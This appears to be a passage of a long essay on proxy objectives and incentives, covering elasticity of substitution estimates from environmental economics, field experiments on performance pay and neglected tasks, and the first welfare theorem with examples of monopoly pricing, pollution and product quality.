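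A developer who can afford to reward the other attributes for a while, for example by paying people to rate them, can also separate direct links from indirect ones. The developer changes each weight slightly, one at a time, and records how every attribute responds. Inverting the resulting table of responses recovers the direct links, as long as the budget is not binding. The developer can also use the table to check the theory. If the system maximizes a single payoff, a small reward for selling must change tidying by as much as an equal reward for tidying changes selling. If the two responses clearly differ, the system is not maximizing such a payoff, and the developer should rely on the measured responses instead of the theorem.

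## Whether gains in the measure can make up for the losses

Suppose a developer finds that a stronger reward doubles one attribute and halves another. Whether people are better off depends on how readily more of the first makes up for less of the second. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Most of the estimates covered here come from environmental economics and concern how far manufactured goods make up for the loss of forests, clean air and wildlife.

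### A welfare function with one dial

Let *M* be the amount of a measured good and *U* the amount of an unmeasured one. (*U* is a quantity here, not a utility function, and σ has nothing to do with the noise in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.) Both start at 1 and carry equal weight. The *constant-elasticity welfare function* is

*W* = (½*M*ᵏ + ½*U*ᵏ)^(1/*k*), where *k* = (σ − 1)/σ.

In *Discounting and Relative Prices*, Hoel and Sterner (2006) interpret σ, the elasticity of substitution, by imagining that people could buy the unmeasured good. If its price rose by 1 percent relative to other goods, people would buy σ percent less of it relative to those goods. A high σ means that they switch easily between it and other goods.

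When σ is infinite, the goods are perfect substitutes and *W* is the average of *M* and *U*. As σ approaches 1, *W* approaches the square root of *M* × *U*. At σ = 0.5 it is 2/(1/*M* + 1/*U*), and as σ approaches zero it approaches the smaller of *M* and *U*. Welfare starts at 1 in every case.

| σ | Welfare if *M* doubles and *U* halves | *M* needed to make up for halving *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.5 |
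| 2 | 1.125 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | No finite amount |
| 0 | 0.5 | No amount |

The same change raises welfare by a quarter in the first row and halves it in the last. At σ = 0.5, if *U* falls to 0.5, even unlimited *M* only brings welfare back to 1. If *U* falls to 0.4, welfare cannot exceed 0.8. Whenever σ is below 1, *U* limits how high welfare can go, so gains in *M* cannot make up for losses in *U* indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition similarly rules out endless compensation.

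When σ is above 1, large enough gains in *M* can make up for any loss of *U*. At σ = 2, for example, people with four units of *M* and no *U* would be as well off as they were at the start. That may be true if *U* is a park, but it is hard to believe if *U* is drinking water.

### The rising price of the scarcer good

The *implicit price* of *U* is the amount of *M* that would just make up for losing one small unit of it. It equals the marginal welfare from *U* divided by the marginal welfare from *M*, which works out as

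*p* = (*M*/*U*)^(1/σ).

When *M* doubles and *U* halves, the ratio *M*/*U* rises from 1 to 4. The price of *U* then rises from 1 to 2 if σ is 2, and to 16 if σ is 0.5. If the two goods grow at rates *g*_M and *g*_U, the price grows at

(*g*_M − *g*_U)/σ.

In Hoel and Sterner's example, consumption grows by 2.5 percent a year, the environment stays constant and σ is 0.5, so the price of environmental quality rises by 5 percent a year.

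Valuing *M* and *U* at fixed prices can misstate the change in welfare. At the starting prices, their total value rises from 2 to 2.5, a gain of 25 percent, whatever σ is. Leaving *U* out gives a gain of 100 percent. But if σ is 0.5, welfare falls by 20 percent. Using the final prices overstates this loss, because with *U* priced at 16 the total falls from 17 to 10.

An accurate account has to keep updating the price. If *s* is the share of *U* in the total value at current prices, welfare grows at the rate (1 − *s*)*g*_M + *s g*_U. When *M* grows faster than *U* and σ is below 1, the price of *U* rises so quickly that *s* approaches 1, even though *U* is a shrinking part of the physical total. Hoel and Sterner use this to prove that if σ is below 1 and the environment declines steadily, welfare must eventually fall, however fast consumption grows. If σ is above 1, *s* approaches zero and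 welfare eventually rises.

Suppose *M* grows by 2 percent a year, *U* shrinks by 1 percent a year, and σ is 0.5. Welfare rises for 23 years, to about 6 percent above its starting level, so someone watching only welfare would see nothing wrong for the first two decades. It then falls, dropping below its starting level after 48 years. At that point, the account at fixed prices still shows a gain of 62 percent.

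*An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) criticized economic models of climate change for this kind of error. The models assumed perfect substitution, so that a dollar's worth of extra goods cancelled a dollar's worth of any kind of climate damage. Sterner and Persson argued that it matters in what ways future generations will be richer, because the environment would become more valuable if people had more gadgets and a worse environment.

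In its 2021 accounts of national wealth, the World Bank valued the benefits of forests other than timber, such as recreation and habitat, over the next hundred years, and assumed that the value per hectare would rise only with inflation. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, recalculated the total with values that rise faster than inflation. The resulting increase depends heavily on σ. It is 40 percent on their central estimate for forests, which implies a σ of about 1.5, but would be 72 percent if σ were 1 and about 280 percent if σ were 0.5, the value that Sterner and Persson assumed.

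### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of σ are indirect. If someone's income and consumption rise by 1 percent while the environment stays the same, the price formula implies that they would pay 1/σ percent more for a small improvement in it. Researchers therefore estimate the income elasticity of willingness to pay and take its inverse as σ. The method assumes that σ is constant, and most of the data come from surveys that ask people what they would pay.

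In *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, Drupp (2016) collected 18 such studies, which implied values of σ from 0.86 to 7.14. All but two were above 1. The lowest came from a study of air quality in Italy that used people's behavior instead of survey answers, whereas the surveys on air quality implied values of about 3 to 5.

The 2025 study by Drupp and colleagues is much larger, with 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies. The income elasticity was 0.59, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, was about 1.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.38 to 2.22. This makes nature and market goods substitutes on the whole. With ecosystem services declining by about 1 percent a year and income growing by 1.8 percent, this elasticity implies that the price of those services should rise by about 1.7 percent a year.

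The narrow interval understates how uncertain the estimate is. Without most of the control variables, the income elasticity fell to 0.38, for a σ of 2.6. It was 0.82 in European studies and 0.28 in Asian ones. It was 1.91 in the quarter of the sample with the highest incomes, which would put σ near 0.5, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers also cite Felix Schläpfer's argument that people anchor on the amounts mentioned in surveys, so their answers vary too little with income. If that is right, the surveys make nature look easier to replace than it is.

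An experiment in Germany had a very different result. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, asked more than 2,000 people to divide a budget between income and donations to plant forest trees, 30 times each at different relative prices. People who treat the two as perfect substitutes put everything into whichever is cheaper, while people who treat them as strong complements choose similar amounts of both at any price. Among the 1,428 people whose choices could be analyzed, the median σ was about 0.4, and fewer than a quarter treated trees and income as substitutes. The results were similar whether or not the choices involved real money.

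This is the first direct measurement of σ for individuals, but it may show little about the loss of nature. The trees and the money were tiny additions to the forests and incomes that participants already had, so a person who cared only about the totals would have put nearly the whole budget into the better deal. The balanced choices probably reflect how people like to divide a gift, or even a preference for equal bars on the screen. They are weaker evidence on whether a richer country could make up for losing its forests.

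Germans may also differ from other people. Heckenhahn and Drupp (2022) combined German surveys, and according to Drupp and colleagues, a later version of that work puts the income elasticity at around 3, which implies a σ of about one third. This agrees with the experiment, even though it comes from the indirect method. For nature as a whole, the evidence does not settle whether σ is above or below 1, because the global surveys favor a value above 1 and the German results favor one below it.

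Using a single σ also ignores differences between people, and these differences raise the average value placed on the scarcer good. Take two people facing a ratio *M*/*U* of 4, one with a σ of 2 and the other with a σ of 0.5. They would give up 2 and 16 units of *M* for a unit of *U*, an average of 9. Someone with the average of their 1/σ values would give up only about 5.7. Drupp and colleagues prove that, for a given average of 1/σ, larger differences between people raise the average willingness to pay unless the two goods are equally abundant.

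Governments that have to choose a number anyway could use the default income elasticity of 1, and hence a σ of 1, proposed in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024). Drupp and colleagues describe it as a balance between survey estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 and expert judgments of up to 2. Compared with a fixed price, this default raises the value of a century of ecosystem services by 131 percent if incomes grow by 2 percent a year, ecosystems hold steady, and the government discounts the future at 2 percent.

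### Floors, and two views of sustainability

A constant σ cannot describe a good that people need to survive. Some economists therefore add a *subsistence level*, *U*₀, an amount of *U* below which nothing else can make up for the shortage. Above *U*₀, the welfare function uses the surplus, *U* − *U*₀, in place of *U*. Below it, welfare depends on *U* alone.

With this change, σ falls as *U* gets scarcer. Drupp simulated an economy in which people need 15 percent of today's ecosystem services to subsist, those services shrink by 0.52 percent a year, and manufactured goods grow by 1.88 percent a year. When the simulation starts from the average of the 18 studies, σ is 2 today, 1.56 after 150 years and 0.66 after 300. It falls below 1 after 255 years, or after 201 if people need 20 percent of today's services. As *U* approaches the floor, its price rises ever faster, without limit.

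The 15 percent is an assumption, and the dates are not forecasts. But the simulation shows why a high σ in today's surveys is poor evidence that gains can make up for large losses. People surveyed while clean water is plentiful reveal how they would trade a little of it, but they might accept no trade at all when the supply is near the floor.

This bears on a long dispute about what a society owes to later generations. Supporters of *weak sustainability* think a society may run down its forests, soils and fisheries if it replaces them with enough machines, knowledge and other wealth. Supporters of *strong sustainability* think it must preserve at least some kinds of nature because other wealth cannot replace them. The global survey estimates favor the weak view for small changes at present levels, but subsistence needs favor the strong view for large ones.

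Averaging σ across nature's many goods creates another problem for the weak view, because σ is likely to be high for some goods and low for others. Sterner and Persson argue that the goods with a low σ will eventually dominate, because their share of total value grows as they become scarce. Their examples are clean water and pollination, which people take for granted when both are plentiful. An average σ of 1.7 across all ecosystem services, even if accurate today, could therefore be badly misleading about the next century.

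Anyone who writes a proxy objective with several measured attributes has to decide whether gains in one can make up for losses in another. Adding up scores with fixed weights treats the attributes as perfect substitutes, so a high enough score for revenue can make up for any score for safety, however low. Setting a minimum for each attribute is better where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low or where people have a subsistence need, but it doesn't help with an attribute that nobody measures.

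### Health, trust and autonomy

The estimates above are for nature, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers for workers' health, customers' trust or people's control over their own lives. For health, governments mostly rely on a convention. According to Drupp and colleagues, official guidelines raise the value of reducing the risk of death in proportion to income, which implies a σ of 1 in this model. This rule is reasonable for small changes in risk, but it can't be used to work out how much extra income would make up for a ruined back.

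It is even harder for researchers to find out how much trust or autonomy someone would give up as its price rose, because people seldom buy either one separately and it isn't clear what a unit of autonomy would be. Any claim that higher sales make up for a loss of trust therefore rests on judgment, and that judgment matters most when the loss is large.

### Production and value together

Suppose an agent that pursues only *M* has two units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of *M* or *U*. It starts with one unit of each good. If nothing else links the goods, the agent moves everything into *M* and ends with two units of *M* and no *U*. If producing *M* also requires *U*, so that *M* can never exceed three times *U*, the agent ends with 1.5 units of *M* and 0.5 units of *U*.

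| σ | Welfare without the production link | Welfare with the production link |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Complementarity in production protects part of *U*, whatever σ is, while complementarity in value only makes the loss of the rest worse.

Production can depend on nature in the same way. *Discounting in the presence of scarce ecosystem services* analyzes an economy that needs ecosystem services to make other goods. If those services grow slowly and producers cannot easily replace them, consumption growth slows too. A planner who cared only about consumption would then have some reason to protect ecosystems. The attributes most at risk are those that production does not need and that nothing else can replace in people's lives. For some workers, freedom from pain that doesn't slow them down is probably one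 of these.

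## What performance pay did to unrewarded tasks

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task can either reduce or increase effort on another, and field experiments have found both results. A bonus for output made workers in Chinese factories less careful about quality. In Indian village schools, a bonus for math and language also raised pupils' science scores. Researchers have to measure something the employer doesn't reward to detect such effects.

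### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers packed clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices, or did simple assembly. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they checked at most 5 percent of the goods for quality and did not note who had made them. Workers therefore had little reason to fear that anyone would trace a mistake to them.

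Each session lasted about three days. After a period of normal work, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay. The other workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Throughout, inspectors working for the researchers secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

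Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by about 16 percent and the defect rate by about 72 percent. The defect rate rose from a low base, with workers making on average 1.2 percent of all possible mistakes after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent under the bonus. The 72 percent is probably so much larger than this gap because the researchers used logarithms, which greatly magnify a change from no defects to a few, and about a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects. Output net of defects still rose, but whether the factories gained depends on how much a faulty alarm costs them once a customer has it.

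The effect of the bonus depended on how the factory normally paid workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and defects by 97 percent. Among workers who already earned piece rates, output rose by less than 4 percent and defects did not change significantly. In the version they published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also report a significant loss of quality only under flat pay. Their explanation is that speed gets harder to increase the faster people work. Workers on piece rates already work fast, so the same bonus increases their speed less and reduces quality less.

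This does not mean that piece rates protect quality. In the model, workers on piece rates had already sacrificed some quality before the experiment began. The experiment could also easily have missed a further rise in defects among these workers. Under flat pay, each additional 1 percent of output came with about 2.2 percent more defects, and at that ratio a 4 percent rise in output would increase defects by less than 10 percent. Nor did the researchers assign base pay at random. Three factories paid flat wages and two paid piece rates, and the factories may have differed in other ways.

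The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over normal work, with no clear increase in defects when the researchers compared different hours worked by the same person. Workers could evidently go somewhat faster without making more mistakes, but quality fell when they were paid extra for speed and not for careful work.

### Paying teachers by test scores or by judgment

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, tested two kinds of performance pay for teachers in 234 schools in a private school system in Pakistan. In some schools, every teacher received a raise of 5 percent. In the others, raises ranged from zero to 10 percent according to the teacher's rank within the school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, and others by a manager's rating. The manager, usually a principal or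 vice principal, could reward whatever he or she thought important. Because the two schemes offered the same range of raises, comparing them isolates the effect of how performance was measured.

After a year, both schemes had raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Pupils also did better on questions from international tests and on material from earlier grades, so they had not simply memorized answers.

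The researchers also surveyed pupils about their love of learning, ethical attitudes, curiosity and interest in public affairs, and asked whether they wanted to change schools. The combined score was 0.05 standard deviations lower under pay by test scores than under pay by managers' ratings. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. Most of the difference came from less love of learning and more pupils wanting to change schools.

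*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Beaconhouse's summary of the trial, reports that pupils' socio-emotional development decreased under test-based pay. That wording is too strong, because the combined score was only 0.03 standard deviations lower than under flat raises, a difference that could easily be chance. Pupils under test-based pay were also somewhat more likely to want to leave than those under flat raises, but this evidence is weak too.

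The evidence on what teachers did is firmer. In recordings of lessons, test preparation took up 0.14 minutes of a 20-minute observation under flat raises and about 0.7 minutes under pay by test scores, a fivefold increase but still less than 4 percent of the time. Under pay by test scores, lessons also involved pupils less, and teachers were more likely to yell. If pupils did come to like school less, the harsher atmosphere is a likelier cause than the extra 35 seconds of test practice, which can hardly put children off learning.

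Basing raises on managers' ratings avoided these effects on average, but the results varied by manager. Managers had set goals for each teacher before the researchers announced the pay schemes. Where raises later depended on the manager's rating, test scores tended to be higher when those goals emphasized them more, and socio-emotional results tended to be worse, though this second finding is less certain. A manager who rewards only test scores may therefore cause much the same harm as a formula that does. The researchers could not show that performance pay had any effect under the worst fifth of managers.

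*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* describes a similar contrast outside schools, in an experiment with the agricultural advisory service in Punjab, Pakistan. Bonuses based on digital records of activity mainly led staff to visit the same farmers again. When supervisors allocated the bonuses under light oversight, they scheduled more training sessions for farmers. Both schemes increased outreach, but rewarding the number of visits gave staff no reason to look for new farmers.

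### Bonuses that helped other subjects

In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, teachers could each earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 paid no bonus. The bonuses depended only on tests in math and Telugu, the local language, and averaged about 3 percent of annual pay.

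After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. The same teacher usually taught a grade all its subjects, so teachers could easily have taken time from science for math and language.

Teachers might have worked harder at every subject, or pupils who read and calculated better might have learned more science from the same teaching. To separate these explanations, the researchers used the pattern in schools without bonuses to predict each pupil's math and language scores from earlier scores and family background. They subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores to measure unexpected progress. Then they compared the science and social studies scores of pupils in schools with and without bonuses who had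 the same predicted scores and unexpected progress.

In this comparison, the remaining difference after two years was 0.01 standard deviations in social studies and −0.05 in science. Pupils in bonus schools would still have been ahead in science if the bonus had led teachers to put special effort into it. Unexpected progress in language was linked to larger gains in both subjects than unexpected progress in math was. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the bonus schools did nothing different for the unpaid subjects, and that better math and especially better language raised the scores in them.

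That is plausible, but the test does not fully establish it. Even without a bonus, a pupil may make unexpected progress in language partly because the teacher works hard at everything, including science. A comparison that holds such progress fixed would then hide what that general effort contributed to science. The test is therefore evidence against extra effort aimed specifically at science, but not against extra effort in general. The small negative figure for science may even reflect some neglect of the subject, which the benefits of better reading more than offset.

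The bonuses did not improve teacher attendance, and about a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day in both groups. Observers saw no clear difference in lessons either. But in interviews, 42 percent of teachers in bonus schools said they had set extra homework before the tests, compared with 20 percent elsewhere, and 16 percent said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent. Extra hours would have let teachers spend more time on math without taking it from science.

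In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed some of the schools for five years. A lottery chose half of the bonus schools to continue for the full period. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in math and 0.35 higher in language than pupils without bonuses. They also scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies.

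These effects are large, but they come from a single year group, and about 56 percent of the original pupils in the schools without bonuses were missing from the fifth-year tests. A similar share was missing in the bonus schools, so the missing pupils probably do not explain the gains. The larger figures don't prove that the benefit to science kept growing, because the two-year results combine individual and group bonuses.

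Group bonuses had much smaller effects than individual ones. After five years, their effects on the paid and unpaid subjects were no longer significant. After the first year, pupils in these schools generally did better than pupils in schools without bonuses only on questions repeated from earlier tests. Pupils therefore made lasting gains in the unpaid subjects only where they also learned more in the paid ones. This fits the idea that reading helps with science, although a general rise in effort under individual bonuses would produce the same pattern.

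### Health care

In 2002, the US agency responsible for Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, began publishing some of its quality measures for nursing homes but not others. Like performance pay, publication gives a nursing home a reason to concentrate on the measures it covers. According to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a study of the program found that the published aspects of quality improved while the unpublished ones became significantly worse. The study could not determine whether residents were worse off overall.

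In 2004, Britain's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which awarded family doctors points for performance on many indicators and converted the points into money. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply* puts the resulting rise in doctors' incomes at 25 percent. Some of the targets concerned advice to smokers. Coleman (2010), in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, argues from observational evidence that these payments merely led doctors to record such advice more often. Because payment depended on a note in the patient's file, which takes less time than a conversation, it mainly rewarded doctors for writing the note.

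*From Volume to Value*, a review of payments for preventive care, found the most consistent improvements in what doctors did, such as screening patients and monitoring diabetes. Effects on patients' health were limited and inconsistent. Most studies lasted between six months and two years, which may be too short for better screening to reduce illness. Health also depends on many things doctors can't control. The evidence therefore supports the claim that payments change the activities they reward, but it doesn't establish how much patients benefit.

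### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Chinese factories | Pakistani schools, pay by test scores | Indian schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the rewarded work on the unrewarded outcome | Speed leaves less time for care | Drilling and strictness may put pupils off | Better reading helps with science |
| Effort before the bonus | Low under flat pay | Unclear | Very low |
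| Could the employer see the unrewarded outcome? | Hardly | Partly | Yes, through extra tests |
| Length of the scheme | One day | One year | Two to five years |
| Unrewarded outcome | Worse under flat pay | Probably slightly worse | Better |

How the rewarded work affects the unrewarded outcome seems to matter most. A worker who packs clocks faster has less time to check each one, and speed doesn't improve a clock. But a child who learns to read better can use that skill in every subject.

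Tasks also competed for time when employers weakened a reward. IZA World of Labor describes a law firm that had paid its partners only for hours billed to clients. The firm reduced that commission and added a bonus for other work, such as training junior lawyers. Partners then spent more time on the other work and billed fewer hours. When Quebec moved some doctors from payment per service to a mix of daily fees and smaller payments per service, the doctors provided fewer billable services but spent longer on each. These changes were not experiments, and organizations often change other things at the same time as pay.

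In India, the rewarded outcome helped produce the unrewarded one, whereas the factory owner looks after workers' health, which is unrewarded, because healthy workers produce more. Learning to read could improve pupils' science even if their teachers cared nothing about science. That benefit disappears if a teacher finds a way to raise language scores without improving pupils' reading.

Slack also matters, but it does not by itself determine whether unrewarded tasks improve or get worse. Indian teachers and the flat-wage workers in China both had plenty of room to work harder, yet the Chinese workers' quality fell. Spare time lets complementary tasks rise together, but it does not make competing tasks complementary. More slack can also let the rewarded task increase further, so any side effect may be larger.

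A bonus is more likely to be worthwhile overall when teachers have slack. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite the economist Derek Neal's argument that where teachers do very little, the gain from harder work can exceed the loss from directing their effort toward tests. They add that good teaching and exam preparation may be fairly similar in India, where exams dominate schooling. Their results may therefore not apply to schools where teachers already work hard or where tests cover little of what children should learn.

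Workers also behave differently when someone can see the unrewarded part of the job. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality. A bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an economics journal that paid its referees for prompt reports. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

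Visibility probably works because people expect consequences, such as losing a promotion or the editor's good opinion. If so, the attribute is indirectly rewarded, even though no bonus depends on it. But visibility cannot explain the Indian gains, because pupils scored higher in science and social studies even in the first year, when schools learned of those tests only a week in advance.

Monitoring can also have drawbacks. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, found that closer monitoring of Chinese workers improved the quality of their work but led more of them to quit. Higher pay increased hours and helped to keep workers. An employer who monitors quality closely may therefore protect it but lose more workers, which the quality measure doesn't include.

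Workers' own motivation can keep them from neglecting unrewarded tasks. *Paying for What Kind of Performance?* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants worked toward a mission and others did not. Without a mission, performance pay increased the rewarded kind of effort and reduced the unrewarded kind. With a mission, it didn't change either much, so the employer gained little from the bonus. This evidence is only suggestive, because a laboratory task is a poor substitute for a career in teaching or nursing.

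Bulte, List and van Soest (2021), in *Incentive Spillovers in the Workplace*, tested whether a bonus damages people's willingness to work after it ends. They used an artificial workplace and a bonus that workers would lose if they performed poorly. Effort on the rewarded task rose, but quality fell when the contract did not mention it. Effort on later tasks did not fall, and may have risen. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, studied a similar bonus at 294 car dealerships. They found that paying sales bonuses in advance and taking them back after missed targets had sizable negative effects, though their estimates are imprecise.

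The length of a study can affect its result in either direction. The Chinese workers were offered the bonus for a single day, which was too short for customers to complain or managers to respond. Under a permanent bonus, a factory might inspect more, which would limit the damage, but workers would also have more time to learn which kinds of carelessness go unnoticed. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention a Kenyan program whose pupils lost their gains after the bonuses ended. Its evaluators thought teachers had aimed at short-term scores instead of lasting learning, although the effects of most school programs fade after the programs end.

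### Outcomes that nobody records

A manager in one of the Chinese factories would have noticed the extra output under the bonus but probably not the extra defects. Suppose workers have 1,000 opportunities to make a mistake and the factory checks 5 percent of them. At the average rates in the experiment, an inspector would expect to find 0.6 mistakes after the encouraging letter and 0.8 under the bonus. The inspector would have to check a very large number of goods to detect a change that small.

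The decline in the American nursing homes became known because inspectors kept recording the aspects of quality that the agency did not publish. Many organizations stop recording the outcomes they do not reward, or never record them. Researchers who rely on an organization's own records then have no data on the outcomes that a bonus is most likely to harm.

Research methods can further limit which aspects of care are studied. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of how the quality of care changed when Britain introduced or withdrew payments to family doctors. It included only studies that measured quality consistently before and after the change. This rule is sensible for estimating effects, but it excludes any aspect of care that nobody recorded beforehand.

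A similar difficulty arises when a health service tries to broaden its goals. In one part of east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national payment scheme for a local one meant to encourage more holistic care. In *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework*, Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) judged the change by the practices' results on the national scheme's indicators. Those indicators could show a loss on the old targets, but they were not designed to measure holistic care.

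In India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for cheating, rote learning, dropouts and neglect of other subjects, and found no evidence that the bonuses had made any of them worse. These checks would not reveal whether pupils enjoyed school less, and Andrabi and Brown later found signs of that harm in Pakistan. Performance pay could therefore have improved schoolwork and somewhat reduced enjoyment in both countries.

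Benefits can go unrecorded as well. If the Indian researchers had tested only math and language, nobody would know that science improved. But harms are probably more likely to go unrecorded, because people tend to neglect the parts of a job that no one is watching. Hong and colleagues make this point about earlier research, much of which found little or no loss of quality. In most of those studies, workers knew their employer could see the unrewarded part of their work.

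## When seeking profit also serves customers

A factory that ships faulty alarms may lose customers even if no inspector records the defects. Since customers can refuse to buy, a firm that wants only profit still has to offer something they want. Economists have proved that, under strict conditions, profit-seeking leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

### The first welfare theorem

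The theorem has three main conditions. First, consumers and firms are price-takers, meaning that none is large enough to affect prices. Second, there is a market for everything that matters to anyone. Goods of different quality count as different goods, so buyers must be able to tell them apart. Third, consumers always want a little more, in the sense that close to any bundle of goods there is another they would prefer.

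Suppose each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand. By the first welfare theorem, the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no feasible change would benefit one person without harming another.

To prove it, let *p* be the list of prices and ω the stock of goods that people own at the start, including their own time. Consumer *i* buys the bundle *x*ᵢ, and firm *j* produces the net output *y*ⱼ, with inputs counted as negative. Suppose another feasible outcome, with bundles *x*′ᵢ and outputs *y*′ⱼ, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

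Anyone who would be better off could not have afforded the new bundle, or they would have bought it. For anyone who would be equally well off, the new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one. If it cost less, that person could have afforded a slightly better bundle close to it. Adding up over all consumers gives

Σ*p*·*x*′ᵢ > Σ*p*·*x*ᵢ = *p*·ω + Σ*p*·*y*ⱼ ≥ *p*·ω + Σ*p*·*y*′ⱼ.

The equality holds because consumers spend everything they have, including the profits they receive as the firms' owners. The last step holds because each firm already chose its most profitable plan. The new bundles would therefore cost more than the total value of the goods available in the new outcome. This means they contain more of some good than is available, so the new outcome is not feasible.

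The last step of the proof relies on profit-seeking. If a firm had passed up a more profitable plan, switching to it might have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. At given prices, profit also measures what a firm adds. A bakery that spends $3 on flour and labor and sells the loaf for $5 has taken things that other buyers valued at about $3 and made something that its customer values at $5 or more. In this setting, profit and consumers' welfare are complementary, and when firms pursue only profit, no mutual gains remain.

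The theorem guarantees only efficiency, which University of Rome Tor Vergata's *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes as a minimal requirement that resources not go to waste. An economy where one person owns everything can be efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave the owner with less. People with nothing to sell have no income, so firms have no reason to produce for them. This would include workers whose labor nobody needs. Under the further conditions of a second theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and leaving the rest to markets. But to do this without distorting how people work and save, it would need detailed information about individuals that governments don't have.

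### Cutting costs and setting prices

Suppose a single firm faces the demand curve *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the number of units it sells, and each unit costs 2 to make. Its profit, (8 − *Q*)*Q*, reaches its maximum of 16 when it sells 4 units at a price of 6. Its customers gain 8, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

If the firm finds a way to make the product at no cost, it will sell 5 units at a price of 5. Profit rises to 25 and the customers' gain to 12.5. The firm wants only the savings, but a lower cost makes extra sales worthwhile, and the firm has to lower its price to make those sales.

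Pricing has a different effect. At a unit cost of 2, the firm and its customers fare as follows.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Cutting the price from 8 to 6 benefits both the firm and its customers. Cuts below 6 still help customers but reduce the firm's profit, so the firm stops there, much as the factory owner stopped improving workers' health at the profit-maximizing level. Competition among many firms would push the price down to 2, leaving customers with a benefit of 32 and the firms with no profit.

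A more capable profit-seeker may therefore be good or bad for customers, depending on what it gets better at. Better engineering helps them, but better pricing may not. If the firm could find out the most each customer would pay for each unit and charge that, it would sell all 8 units, earn 32 and leave customers with no gain. That outcome is efficient, so efficiency does not guarantee that customers benefit.

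### Harm to people outside the sale

A firm can also cut its costs by shifting them to third parties. Suppose the monopolist cuts its unit cost from 2 to 0 by dumping waste in a river instead of treating it, and the waste from each unit does 3 worth of harm to people downstream. The firm gains 9 and its customers gain 4.5, but people downstream lose 15.

The theorem does not cover this case. Its framework implicitly assumes no *externalities*, meaning effects on people who take no part in the transaction, as a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the proof points out. Economists can also describe pollution as a missing market, a broad use of the term that *Incomplete Markets* (1991) mentions. Nobody sells the use of the river. If the people downstream owned it and charged 3 for each unit's waste, the firm would go back to treating it for 2.

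More competition would make the pollution worse. If many firms all dumped their waste, the price would fall to 0, and customers would take 10 units and gain 50 instead of 32. People downstream would lose 30, so the total gain would fall from 32 to 20. A firm that kept treating its waste would have to charge at least 2 and would sell nothing. Clean water competes with profit here, and customers share the firms' interest in dumping because it makes the product cheaper.

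### Quality

A monopolist may offer the wrong quality even when customers can see exactly what they are buying. In 1975, Spence traced this to prices, which don't show how much quality is worth to people who would buy anyway.

For example, suppose Ann would pay 9 for a phone and Ben would pay 6, and a phone costs nothing to make. The firm sells to both at 6 and earns 12. A better battery would cost 2 per phone and is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben. With the better battery, the firm could sell to both at 7 and earn 10, or sell only to Ann at 13 and earn 11. The firm therefore keeps the old battery, although the better one is worth a total of 5 to Ann and Ben and would cost only 4 for both phones.

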